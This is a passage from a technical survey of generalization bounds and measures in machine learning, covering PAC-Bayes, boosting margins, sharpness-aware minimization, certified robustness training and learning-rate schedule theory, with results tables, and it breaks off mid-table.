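Dziugaite and colleagues argued that even this average hides too much. They tested 24 of the measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, and grouped the pairs by the exact change of setting, such as an increase in depth from 4 to 5 with everything else fixed. For each change, they trained ten networks at each of the two settings, using different random seeds. They counted how often a measure pointed in the wrong direction, leaving out differences too small to distinguish from noise. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one change.

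Suppose a measure is always right about 90 changes of setting and always wrong about the other 10. Its average error is 10%, but its error in the worst setting is 100%. Using more random seeds would not correct the 10 failures, because they are systematic.

Dziugaite and colleagues prefer the worst score because they want to test explanations of generalization, and an explanation that predicts the wrong direction of effect for one change of depth is at best incomplete. A practitioner choosing from a broad mix of settings like the benchmark's can use an average, preferably one that weights each mistake by how much it increases test error. A practitioner tuning only the depth needs the score for depth. The worst score matters most to people who cannot check whether their problem resembles the benchmark, as is usually the case without held-out data.

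A measure that predicts well in one set of experiments may fail in another. Several measures predicted the effect of depth well in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Dziugaite and colleagues used other ranges of settings and no dropout, and found that no measure did much better on average than a coin flip at predicting the effect of depth on CIFAR-10. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. The effect of width was also hard to predict, but this is less worrying because only 328 of the 4,000 changes in width made a difference larger than the noise, so a wrong choice would rarely have mattered much.

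Zhang and Louis found even greater sensitivity in the path norm, the best of the norm-based measures in the table. It combines the products of the weights along every path through a network. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. With the optimizer Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was near 0.1 and moved up and down as the training set grew. With a learning rate of 0.001, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error hardly differed between the two learning rates. When they corrupted an increasing share of the training labels, the same change of learning rate reversed the trend in the path norm.

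A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier under such changes, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. That is a serious fault in an explanation of generalization, but it matters less when choosing settings for a single dataset. The PAC-Bayes bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis does track the difficulty of the data, but it has the same value for every optimizer and learning rate, so it can't help to choose between them.

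### Why the measures fail

One problem is that weights can grow without changing a network's predictions. Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that an ordinary training run has a counterpart with an exponentially increasing learning rate. With suitable weight decay, the two runs make identical predictions at every step, but the weights in the second run become enormous, as does any measure that depends on their raw size. Defenders of such measures reply that the optimizer can affect generalization, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis accept this, and object only to large changes in a measure when the predictions and the test error stay the same.

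Bounds can also rank models wrongly when the models were trained on different amounts of data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but two well-known bounds based on weight norms grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds grew because the norms in their numerators increased faster than the √n in their denominators. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to less than a third of its value while the bounds would become more than six times as large, so someone who relied on these bounds to decide whether to add training data would leave it out.

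This was an unfavourable case because each training step used only one example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Most of the measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested correctly predicted the effect of more data, with exceptions mainly in shallow, narrow networks. But Nagarajan and Kolter also show that the difficulty can lie in uniform convergence itself, the method behind most of these bounds.

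The simplest example is a linear classifier trained on n examples, with labels y of +1 or −1, each equally likely. Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, where D is much larger than n. Each has variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is about 32. The weights start at zero, and each training example adds y times its input to them. The signal weights therefore end up as 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

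1. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 in the correct direction. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. The classifier then gets fewer than one new example in 20,000 wrong.
2. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32 in the correct direction. The total is about 36, and the training error is zero.
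3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, and keep the signals and labels. The noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.
4. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

Uniform convergence lets us discard a collection of unlucky datasets with total probability δ. On every remaining dataset, all the classifiers under consideration must have an observed error close to their true error. Nagarajan and Kolter make this condition as easy as possible to meet by considering only the classifiers that the algorithm would learn from the remaining datasets. If δ is at most 1/4, the union bound gives a probability of at least 1/2 that a random dataset and its reversal both remain. In at least one such pair, therefore, the classifier learned from the original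 has a tiny true error. Its error on the reversal is 100%, so any uniform convergence bound must be close to 1. Discarding the reversed dataset doesn't solve the problem, because each classifier has a different one and the discarded collection must be the same for all of them.

A held-out test avoids this difficulty because it only has to be accurate for one classifier. The theorem covers the usual two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between the two errors in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter extend it to standard PAC-Bayes bounds. They found the same effect in a wide neural network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. Explicit regularization, such as weight decay, might avoid the problem. The theorem concerns guarantees rather than rankings, so the measured growth with n is the more direct warning for choosing settings.

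Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training data, the trained classifier and the class of possible classifiers is uniformly tight when the class's VC dimension d is large and at least twice the number of training examples n.

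To see why, take d points that the class can label in every possible way, and suppose that a classifier fits all n training examples. If the algorithm that produced it happened to favour the true labelling, the classifier's true error is 0. If the algorithm instead guessed the labels of the points it had not seen, which are at least half of all the points, about half of the guesses are wrong and the true error is about 1/4 or more. The bound has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same number, and that number differs from the true error by about 1/8 or more in at least one case.

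Taking the algorithm into account only partly solves the problem. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently rich classes, an algorithm that learns certain functions well cannot have a bound that is tight for every distribution. One example involves parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. For a natural family of algorithms, every estimate of the error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 14% on some distributions.

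Choosing a setting does not require a uniformly tight bound. But if the unseen labels can be anything, either of two classifiers that fit the training data could be the better one, and no formula that uses only the classifiers and the training data can determine which. Real data are more regular, and the theorem may not apply to a bound that makes explicit assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge the view that uniform tightness is unimportant, because one can check empirically whether a bound is tight for a particular model. That check requires held-out data, and anyone with enough of it can use it to choose the model directly.

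### When held-out data is missing or scarce

Sometimes there is plenty of held-out data, but none from the conditions in which people will use the model. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) studied this case with networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted or slightly altered versions. They asked which selection method would find the run with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, without seeing any of those images. They scored each method by its average regret over 26 sets of candidate runs, where 0 means the method picked the best run in a set and 1 means it picked the worst.

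| Selection method | Average regret | Choices among the best 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.132 | 58% |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 65% |
| Accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 | 58% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |
| Loss on held-out ordinary images | 0.435 | 23% |

This is one of the better results for generalization measures. Sharpness did at least as well as held-out accuracy, though the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 for sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for held-out accuracy). The result for held-out loss shows that even held-out data can be a poor guide with the wrong score or when conditions change. Reliability again depended on which hyperparameter varied. For one of the three architectures, many measures were no better than chance when only the learning rate varied, but did much better when only weight decay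 varied.

The network with the smallest gap is not always the best one. A network with 80% training accuracy and 60% accuracy on altered images has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 70%, but it is less accurate on both. The main analysis limits this problem by including only runs with an average training loss of at most 0.01. Each misclassified image adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss, so such a run misclassifies at most about 1.4% of its training images, at least with dropout switched off. However, Nakai and colleagues did not fix that threshold in advance, and they do not claim that sharpness finds the most accurate network.

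The more familiar difficulty is a small dataset, where holding out examples leaves noticeably less data for training. Cross-validation helps because it uses each example for both training and validation, in different rounds, and it need not take much computation. Wainer and Cawley (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters*, compared 15 procedures on 121 datasets. They concluded that, for choosing SVM settings, it is enough to split the data into two parts when there are 1,000 or more examples and three parts when there are fewer.

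For neural networks, the noisy oracle shows roughly how small a held-out set must be for a measure to do as well. If a network gets 20% of images wrong, its error rate on m held-out images has a standard deviation of √(0.16/m). That is 5 percentage points for 64 images and 2 points for 400, which match the noise levels of the two oracles in the table of Jiang and colleagues. Over all pairs of networks, their best sharpness measure did slightly better than a test on 64 held-out images would have done, and much worse than a test on 400. For changes to a single hyperparameter, where the differences between networks are smaller, it did slightly better than a test on 400. This comparison probably overstates how well the measure does, because networks tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, and the sampling error they share cancels out when one compares them.

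CIFAR-10 has enough training images that holding out 400 would make almost no difference. Someone with only 500 examples can't spare 400, so a measure that needs no held-out data would be useful to them. But Jiang and colleagues did not test sharpness on networks trained with so few examples.

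## Training a model to minimise a bound

The measures in the previous section compare trained models. An algorithm can also train a model by minimising a bound. This is a harder test, because an optimiser can lower the bound without reducing the true error.

### Boosting and the smallest margin

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, such as small decision trees, by a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, adds one tree per round and trains it with extra weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. An early bound on its true error was the training error plus a term of order √(Td/n), where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the class of trees, and n is the number of training examples. Judging by this bound, AdaBoost should have overfitted as T grew. In experiments, however, the test error often kept falling after the training error reached zero.

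Bartlett, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the margin*, explained this by how decisive the votes are. In boosting, the margin of a training example is the weighted share of trees that vote for its correct label minus the weighted share that vote against it. If ten trees have equal weight and eight are right, the margin is 0.6. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, give the resulting bound for any positive θ, leaving out constants and logarithms:

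true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + √( d / (nθ²) ).

The number of rounds no longer appears. If most margins are large, one can choose a large θ and both terms are small.

In 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman proved a sharper bound that depends on the smallest margin of any training example, and designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to make that margin as large as possible. AdaBoost gives each tree the voting weight ½ ln((1+γ)/(1−γ)), where γ is the tree's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones on the reweighted examples. From this, arc-gv subtracts ½ ln((1+μ)/(1−μ)), where μ is the smallest margin so far. With γ = 0.6 and μ = 0.5, the weight drops from 0.69 to 0.14, so a tree gets little weight unless γ is well above μ.

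Breiman used trees with 16 leaves in both arc-gv and AdaBoost, to keep d equal. Arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost and a higher test error in almost every case. Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
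|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| DNA splice sites | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |

Their reply to Breiman is in the last column. Arc-gv's trees had the same number of leaves but were deeper, and there are many more possible 16-leaf trees if deep ones are allowed. Arc-gv therefore raised the margins by using a richer class of trees, which increases d in the same bound. Its individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets. The explanation is weakest for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths were almost equal but arc-gv had nearly twice the error.

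Reyzin and Schapire then tried decision stumps, which are trees with a single split and so all have the same depth. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, mostly by small amounts. But arc-gv no longer had higher margins overall. On the breast cancer data, its average margin was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for AdaBoost. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether higher margins help when complexity is equal.

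A cleaner test is to keep the trees and change only their votes. Grove and Schuurmans had done this in 1998 with LP-AdaBoost, which takes the classifiers that AdaBoost found and computes the voting weights that maximize the smallest margin. Test error usually went up, and the complexity of the trees can't be the reason because the trees hadn't changed. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, responded with a bound that depends on the whole distribution of margins and is always tighter than Breiman's. With stumps, its predictions matched the test errors on 11 of 12 large datasets, and it made no prediction for the twelfth. With eight-leaf trees on small datasets, they matched on only one of five. The bound was above 0.5 for most datasets, so it was useful only for comparisons.

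Martinez and Gray (2019) went further in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance*, reweighting AdaBoost's trees so that no margin fell and, where possible, all of them rose. This should help under any definition of "higher margins". In one example, with 500 trees on credit data, every margin rose by at least 0.03, yet test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. Across 20 datasets and four ensemble sizes, with four-leaf trees, reweighting lowered test error in 12 of the 80 comparisons and raised it in 10. The rest were ties, some because the margins had no room to rise. Reweighting did best with 1,000 trees, where it lowered test error on six datasets and raised it on one.

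Margin bounds can rank modern boosting programs wrongly. In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) used data about forest cover to compare AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used program that fits each new tree to the remaining errors. LightGBM's average margin was 0.028, against 0.170 for AdaBoost, and its trees were slightly deeper, so both terms of the bound favoured AdaBoost. But LightGBM had the lower test error, 2.9% against 3.3%. Most of its trees barely change most predictions, which lowers the margins without making the vote less reliable. When Grønlund and colleagues added the size of each tree's predictions to the bound, it ranked the two programs correctly. They also showed that the older bounds are nearly tight for some data distributions, so a better proof using the same quantities could not have corrected the ranking.

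Reyzin and Schapire's reply successfully defends the theorem, which Breiman's experiment never contradicted, but it doesn't justify the advice. Arc-gv maximized one quantity in a bound while another got worse, and LP-AdaBoost did badly even with the trees held fixed. Breiman's bound was the sharper of the two available in 1999, yet following it led to a worse algorithm. The tighter radius-margin bounds for support vector machines failed in a similar way.

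### PAC-Bayes as a training objective

A PAC-Bayes bound includes both the training error and a penalty for complexity, so minimising it should avoid the problem with arc-gv. For a neural network, P and Q are usually Gaussian distributions over the weights. Training adjusts the centre and spread of Q, and the bound then applies to a network whose weights are drawn from Q. The practitioner still has to choose how heavily to penalise the KL divergence, how broad to make P, and how much data to use to find a good centre for P.

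One of the tightest versions, due to Olivier Catoni, makes the penalty explicit. For any positive β that one fixes beforehand, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once,

average true error ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β · average training error − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−β) ).

For a given β, the Q that minimizes the right-hand side is the one that minimizes

average training error + KL(Q‖P) / (βn).

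Once β is set, the bound determines the weight on the KL term. People often make this weight much smaller, which is equivalent to choosing a large β, because the full penalty can hold Q so close to P that the network learns little. With a training error of 0.05, a KL divergence of 5,000 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.21 for β = 1.5 and 0.45 for β = 10. The final certificate is still valid with a weaker penalty, because the bound holds for every Q, however it was found. One can train with β = 10 and then compute the bound with β = 1.5, as long as one chose the second value in advance, but training then no longer optimises Q for the best certificate.

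The spread of P has an exact optimum too. Suppose the network has p weights, P has standard deviation σ in every direction, Q has standard deviation s, and their centres are a distance D apart. The KL divergence is smallest when σ² = s² + D²/p, where it equals

(p/2) · ln( 1 + D²/(ps²) ).

Since D depends on the trained network, nobody can set σ to this value before seeing the data. The usual solution is to list K values beforehand, try them all and add ln K to the KL divergence. With 100 values this adds 4.6 nats, which is trivial when divided by 50,000 examples but comes to 0.15 when divided by 30.

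For a million weights, s = 0.1 and D = 10, the KL divergence is about 4,975. With 50,000 examples, the square-root form of the bound from the first section then gives a margin of 0.22. If one first trains on half of the data and centres P on the result, the remaining training might move the weights by only 2. The KL divergence then drops to 200, and the margin falls to 0.065 even though only 25,000 examples are left for the bound. If all the learning happens on the first part of the data, Q equals P and the bound becomes an ordinary held-out test of a randomized network. A certificate obtained this way is tight largely because of data that the first stage of training did not use.

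Dziugaite and Roy (2017) and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) used PAC-Bayes to obtain informative bounds for neural networks, which parameter counting could not provide. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) cites both results but adds that Dziugaite's group later acknowledged that a held-out test would give tighter bounds.

PAC-Bayes should have its greatest advantage on small datasets, where holding out examples damages training. Foong and colleagues tested this on datasets of about 30 to 60 examples. They used many simple, synthetic classification tasks with one input to optimize the prior, the learning algorithm and the formula of the bound. The resulting PAC-Bayes certificates were about as good as held-out certificates from the Chernoff bound, a common formula, but worse than those from the exact binomial calculation, even though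 the held-out method left less data for training.

Part of the reason applies even before any learning. Suppose a fixed classifier makes 2 errors on 30 fresh examples. At 90% confidence, its true error is below 0.168 by the binomial calculation, 0.207 by the Chernoff bound, and 0.289 by the standard PAC-Bayes bound with Q equal to P. The PAC-Bayes bound is looser than the Chernoff bound because it has an extra term, ln(2√n)/n, which is negligible for large n. It may be possible to remove that term, but Foong and colleagues show that no bound from the usual PAC-Bayes proof can reduce to the binomial result, so matching the best held-out test would take a new kind of proof.

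The penalty can be used to tune hyperparameters as well as to produce a certificate. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization* (Cherian, Taube and colleagues, 2020) uses one for tuning where held-out data alone fail. Some methods adjust thousands or millions of hyperparameters by gradient descent on the held-out error, and with that many, the search can overfit the held-out examples.

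Their remedy adds a penalty to the held-out error. At each training step, they compare the gradient on the training data with the gradient on the held-out data. The penalty is a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The derivation treats training as a noisy process that ends in a distribution Q. It takes P to be the result of a similar process on the held-out data, with enough added noise that no single example matters much. The gradient differences then bound the KL divergence between Q and P.

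In one test, Cherian and colleagues generated 500 examples with 500 input features, only two of which were related to the label. Selecting features by held-out error kept adding unrelated ones. With the penalty, the best-scoring model contained only the two related features. In a second test, they trained image classifiers on 50 pictures and held out 50 more. They gave every weight its own weight-decay setting, which for one network meant over 12 million hyperparameters. Without the penalty, the networks classified at least 98% of the held-out pictures correctly but did far worse on new ones. The penalty raised test accuracy by an average of 12% over the simpler method of picking the network with the smallest weights among those with the best held-out accuracy.

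The bound behind this success is vacuous. Most of its size comes from terms that don't depend on the hyperparameters, so it is a real example of the even slack described in the first section. The theory helped less in setting the weight of the penalty. In the image tests, Cherian and colleagues chose the weight that gave the lowest error on new data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, although they report similar results over a wide range of weights.

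### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness did well at ranking trained networks, and in 2020 Foret and colleagues introduced a training method based on it, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights and steps downhill. SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. It therefore favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss.

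The PAC-Bayes argument for SAM starts with Gaussian noise on the weights, which plays the part of Q. The bound limits the average true loss of the noisy network. If noise does not improve the network on average, the same limit covers the network without noise. And since nearly all the noise stays within some radius ρ, the average training loss under noise is at most about the worst training loss within that radius. The result has the form

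true loss ≤ worst training loss within distance ρ + a penalty that shrinks as ρ grows.

For large networks, the bound gives no useful value for ρ, even though its first term grows with ρ and its penalty shrinks. Suppose a network has p = 1,000,000 weights, forming a vector of length 10, with a prior centred on zero and 50,000 training examples. Noise of typical length ρ then has a KL divergence of at least (p/2) · ln(1 + 100/ρ²). At ρ = 0.05, a common choice, the square-root penalty is about 7, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing the penalty below 1 would require ρ to be above 21, more than twice the length of the weight vector. Practitioners choose ρ by trial.

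The argument also doesn't justify SAM's main feature, its use of the worst-case disturbance. The last step replaces the average over random disturbances with the worst case, which loosens the bound. If SAM worked because it made the bound small, training with random noise should work at least as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in 2022 that the PAC-Bayes justification is incomplete. As in the ranking experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the worst direction seems to contain useful information that the tighter bound leaves out.

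People now use the same reasoning in safety training. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies SAM to language models trained on pairs of responses, one safer than the other. Its method, ShaPO, perturbs only the 1% of neurons most closely associated with safety. The paper measures the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a judge model labels the response unsafe.

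Yang and colleagues support the method with a PAC-Bayes bound on the generalization gap, of order

√( d · sharpness / (ρ²n) ) + a term for the undisturbed weights,

where d is now the number of disturbed directions. For small ρ, sharpness at a minimum is roughly proportional to ρ², so ρ cancels and the bound can't recommend a radius. The proof also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, while the preference loss they train on has no upper limit. The bound does suggest a trade-off in how many neurons to disturb, since disturbing more raises d and shrinks the last term. The experiments had such an optimum, at about 1%, but it took experiments to find it.

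An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ShaPO had an average attack success rate of 1.4% on four benchmarks that differed from the training data, compared with 22.9% under DPO, the standard preference method. Most of that improvement does not require SAM, since Dr.DPO, a variant designed for unreliable labels, reached 2.1% without it. A controlled comparison adds SAM to plain DPO to isolate its effect. The table shows attack success rates on the four benchmarks.

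| Neurons disturbed during training | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random selection | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-related 1% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The gain of two to three percentage points is worthwhile. On prompts like those in training, however, one judge rated the selective version slightly worse than plain DPO and the other rated it slightly better. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 89 minutes instead of 46.

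### Training for certified robustness

An image classifier's prediction can change when someone alters every pixel slightly. A robustness certificate proves that no alteration up to a given size will change the prediction for a particular image. Computing the exact worst case is too slow for large networks, so most methods compute an upper limit on how far each output can move. Certified training then minimises the loss at that limit.

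The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. These bounds are loose because IBP doesn't track how units relate to each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Tighter methods track such relations with linear formulas.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five methods. They measured each method's tightness by how much it could certify on the same normally trained network, with higher numbers meaning tighter. They then used each method to train a network on MNIST and counted the test images that the method could certify when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

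| Method | Tightness | Images certified after training | Loss continuous in the weights | Highly sensitive to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | No |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | Yes |

The loosest bound produced the best network. Results on three other datasets were similar, with one exception where CROWN-IBP (R) beat IBP by 0.7 points. This can't be a fault in the bounds themselves, because Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter method has at least as many certified images. That applies to hBox and IBP, so there is a network that hBox certifies on at least 86.8% of the images, but gradient descent didn't find it.

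Their explanation is in the last two columns. CROWN switches between two formulas for a unit's lower limit, using whichever is tighter. In a small example from the paper, the lower limit on an output jumps from 1 to 0 as a weight crosses zero. A gradient computed on one side of the jump does not reflect it. DeepZ has no jumps, but its limits are very complicated functions of the weights. When the first-layer weights shift along the gradient, each IBP limit changes along straight-line segments, while the corresponding DeepZ limit is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 for a network with three weight layers of 100 units. Such a function can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

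Further experiments by Jovanović and colleagues support this account. When they widened IBP's intervals, certified accuracy fell from about 85% to 80% and eventually to 13%, so tightness does help when the loss stays equally smooth. They also built versions that were tighter than a widened IBP but had jumps. With few jumps, the tighter version reached 81.8%, compared with 80.0% for the widened IBP, but with very many jumps it dropped to 57.0%. Attempts to repair the tight methods usually improved one property but worsened another. None of the repaired methods beat IBP, although training on a mixture of IBP and CROWN-IBP often did.

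IBP also benefits from being part of the training objective. It certifies very little on a normally trained network because its bounds there are loose. Minimising the IBP loss penalises this looseness as well as the network's real weakness, which pushes the network towards weights for which interval arithmetic is accurate. A bound that is loose on existing networks can therefore be tight on a network trained to minimise it.

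## Setting the learning rate and its schedule

The bounds discussed so far limit the error of a trained model. Optimisation theory also has bounds on how far the loss can still be above its lowest possible value after a given number of training steps. People use these bounds to choose learning rates, the task where worst-case bounds have their best record.

Gradient descent trains a model by many small corrections. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the other way:

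new weights = old weights − γ · η_t · gradient.

Here γ is the base learning rate, and the schedule η_t is a multiplier that can change from step to step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes little compute but is noisy. If the rate is too low, training takes more steps than necessary, and if it is too high, the weights overshoot.

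Most schedules begin with a short warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. After warmup, a constant schedule keeps the rate fixed, a cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave, and linear decay lowers it in a straight line to zero. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) keeps the rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, often the last 20% of the steps.

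### From a bound to a learning rate

The classical analysis assumes that the loss is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Let D be the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, and G an upper limit on the length of the gradient. With a constant rate γ, each step changes the squared distance to the best weights by at most γ²G² minus 2γ times the current excess loss, on average over the random batches. The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so after T steps

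average excess loss ≤ D²/(2γT) + γG²/2.

The minimum is at γ = D/(G√T), where the bound equals DG/√T.

This covers the average over all steps, and therefore the best step, but practitioners normally use the weights from the last step. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved a bound for the last step under any schedule. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, worked with it in a form that, for gradients of constant size, simplifies to

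excess loss after the last step ≤ aD²/γ + bG²γ.

The number a is 1 divided by twice the sum of the multipliers η_t. The number b is a longer sum over the same multipliers, and it grows if the rate stays high until the end. The first term falls as γ rises, because longer steps cover the distance D sooner. The second term rises, because longer steps also keep the weights jumping around the minimum. The best rate is

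γ* = (D/G) · √(a/b).

For linear decay over T steps, a is about 1/T and b is about 1. The best rate is then D/(G√T), so it halves when the run is four times as long. The table lists the formula's values for 50,000 steps without warmup.

| Schedule | Smallest bound, in units of DG/√T | Best base rate, in units of D/(G√T) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.52 | 0.28 |
| WSD, 20% cooldown | 2.16 | 0.51 |
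| Cosine | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The bound can't supply the base learning rate, because D is unknown until the best weights are found and G is unknown before training. But D and G affect γ* only through the factor D/G, which cancels out when comparing two schedules or two run lengths on the same problem. One sweep over learning rates is enough to measure this factor, and the formula then gives the best rate for other schedules and lengths.

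The factor of two in the bound matters as little as the constants in the earlier examples. Defazio and colleagues also prove a sharper theorem for linear decay, which halves the bound to DG/√T without changing the best rate, D/(G√T).

### Tests on language models

Schaipp and colleagues first compared the bound with the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model built like Meta's Llama models. The bound, calculated after each step of a run, followed a curve much like that of the measured validation loss. Under WSD, both fall slowly for most of the run and then drop suddenly during the cooldown. The bound also puts the best base rate for the cosine schedule at about twice the best rate for WSD. In the real runs, the best rates were 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for WSD.

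Suppose someone has tuned WSD for 50,000 steps and decides to train for longer. They can reuse the first 40,000 steps, where the rate was constant, but the best rate falls as the run gets longer. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to calculate how far to cut the rate after step 40,000 so that the original base rate would remain optimal for the whole schedule. The rate drops to 0.525 of its value for a run twice as long and to 0.375 for one four times as long. These cuts are deeper than the 0.71 and 0.5 that the 1/√T rule gives, because the first 40,000 steps have already run at a rate that is too high for the longer run.

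They tried both cuts on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, with continued training at the old rate as the baseline. The cuts lowered the validation loss by about 0.01. To match this, the baseline would have needed about 6,000 more steps (6%) in the 100,000-step run and 14,500 more (7.25%) in the 200,000-step run. An estimate from published scaling laws gave similar figures. The gain was larger for the larger model. However, the loss fell more slowly after the cut than they had expected from the bound. For the 100,000-step run, starting the cooldown at step 40,000 lowered the loss even more, although they had judged from the bound that the lower constant rate would be better.

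The second test varied the schedule. Under the bound, the best rate for linear decay is about twice (e^0.7 times) the best rate for WSD with a 20% cooldown. Schaipp and colleagues trained the smaller model with four base rates and seven cooldown lengths, and estimated the best rate for each length. The estimates followed the theoretical curve almost perfectly. Linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. Because they had only four rates per schedule, they interpolated using a curve of the form A/γ + Bγ + C, taken from the bound. This could make the agreement look somewhat better than it is, but it could not have produced the doubling by itself.

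It is surprising that this works, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex and the theorem covers plain SGD. Schaipp and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. They have no explanation for why the convex theory fits so well. A check on ImageNet, a large image dataset, was closer to the theorem's setting because it used SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. The cosine schedule again needed about twice the rate of WSD, and linear decay with the transferred rate again did better than WSD.

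### Linear decay

Minimising the classical bound would have led to a constant schedule instead. For a general schedule, the bound's smallest value is DG times the square root of the sum of the squared multipliers, divided by the sum of the multipliers. This is lowest when all the multipliers are equal, where it is DG/√T, the same guarantee that Defazio and colleagues prove for linear decay. The two results differ only in which weights they cover. When Schaipp and colleagues repeated their calculations with the classical bound, its curve did not resemble the measured loss.

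Linear decay gives each gradient the same weight in the final parameters as it would have in the average of all the parameters visited during a run with a constant learning rate. In that average, the first gradient affects nearly every term, while a gradient from halfway through affects only half of them, so the gradient at step t of T has a weight of 1 − t/T. Linear decay applies this weight directly by multiplying the step size by 1 − t/T.

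Defazio and colleagues compared schedules on ten deep-learning tasks and tuned the base rate separately for each schedule. Theorists derive the constant, 1/√t and 1/t schedules from three common sets of assumptions. The table shows some of the results. Lower values are better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Task | Constant | 1/√t | 1/t | Cosine | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
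| CIFAR-10, test error (%) | 8.04 | 6.37 | 5.42 | 4.27 | 4.35 |
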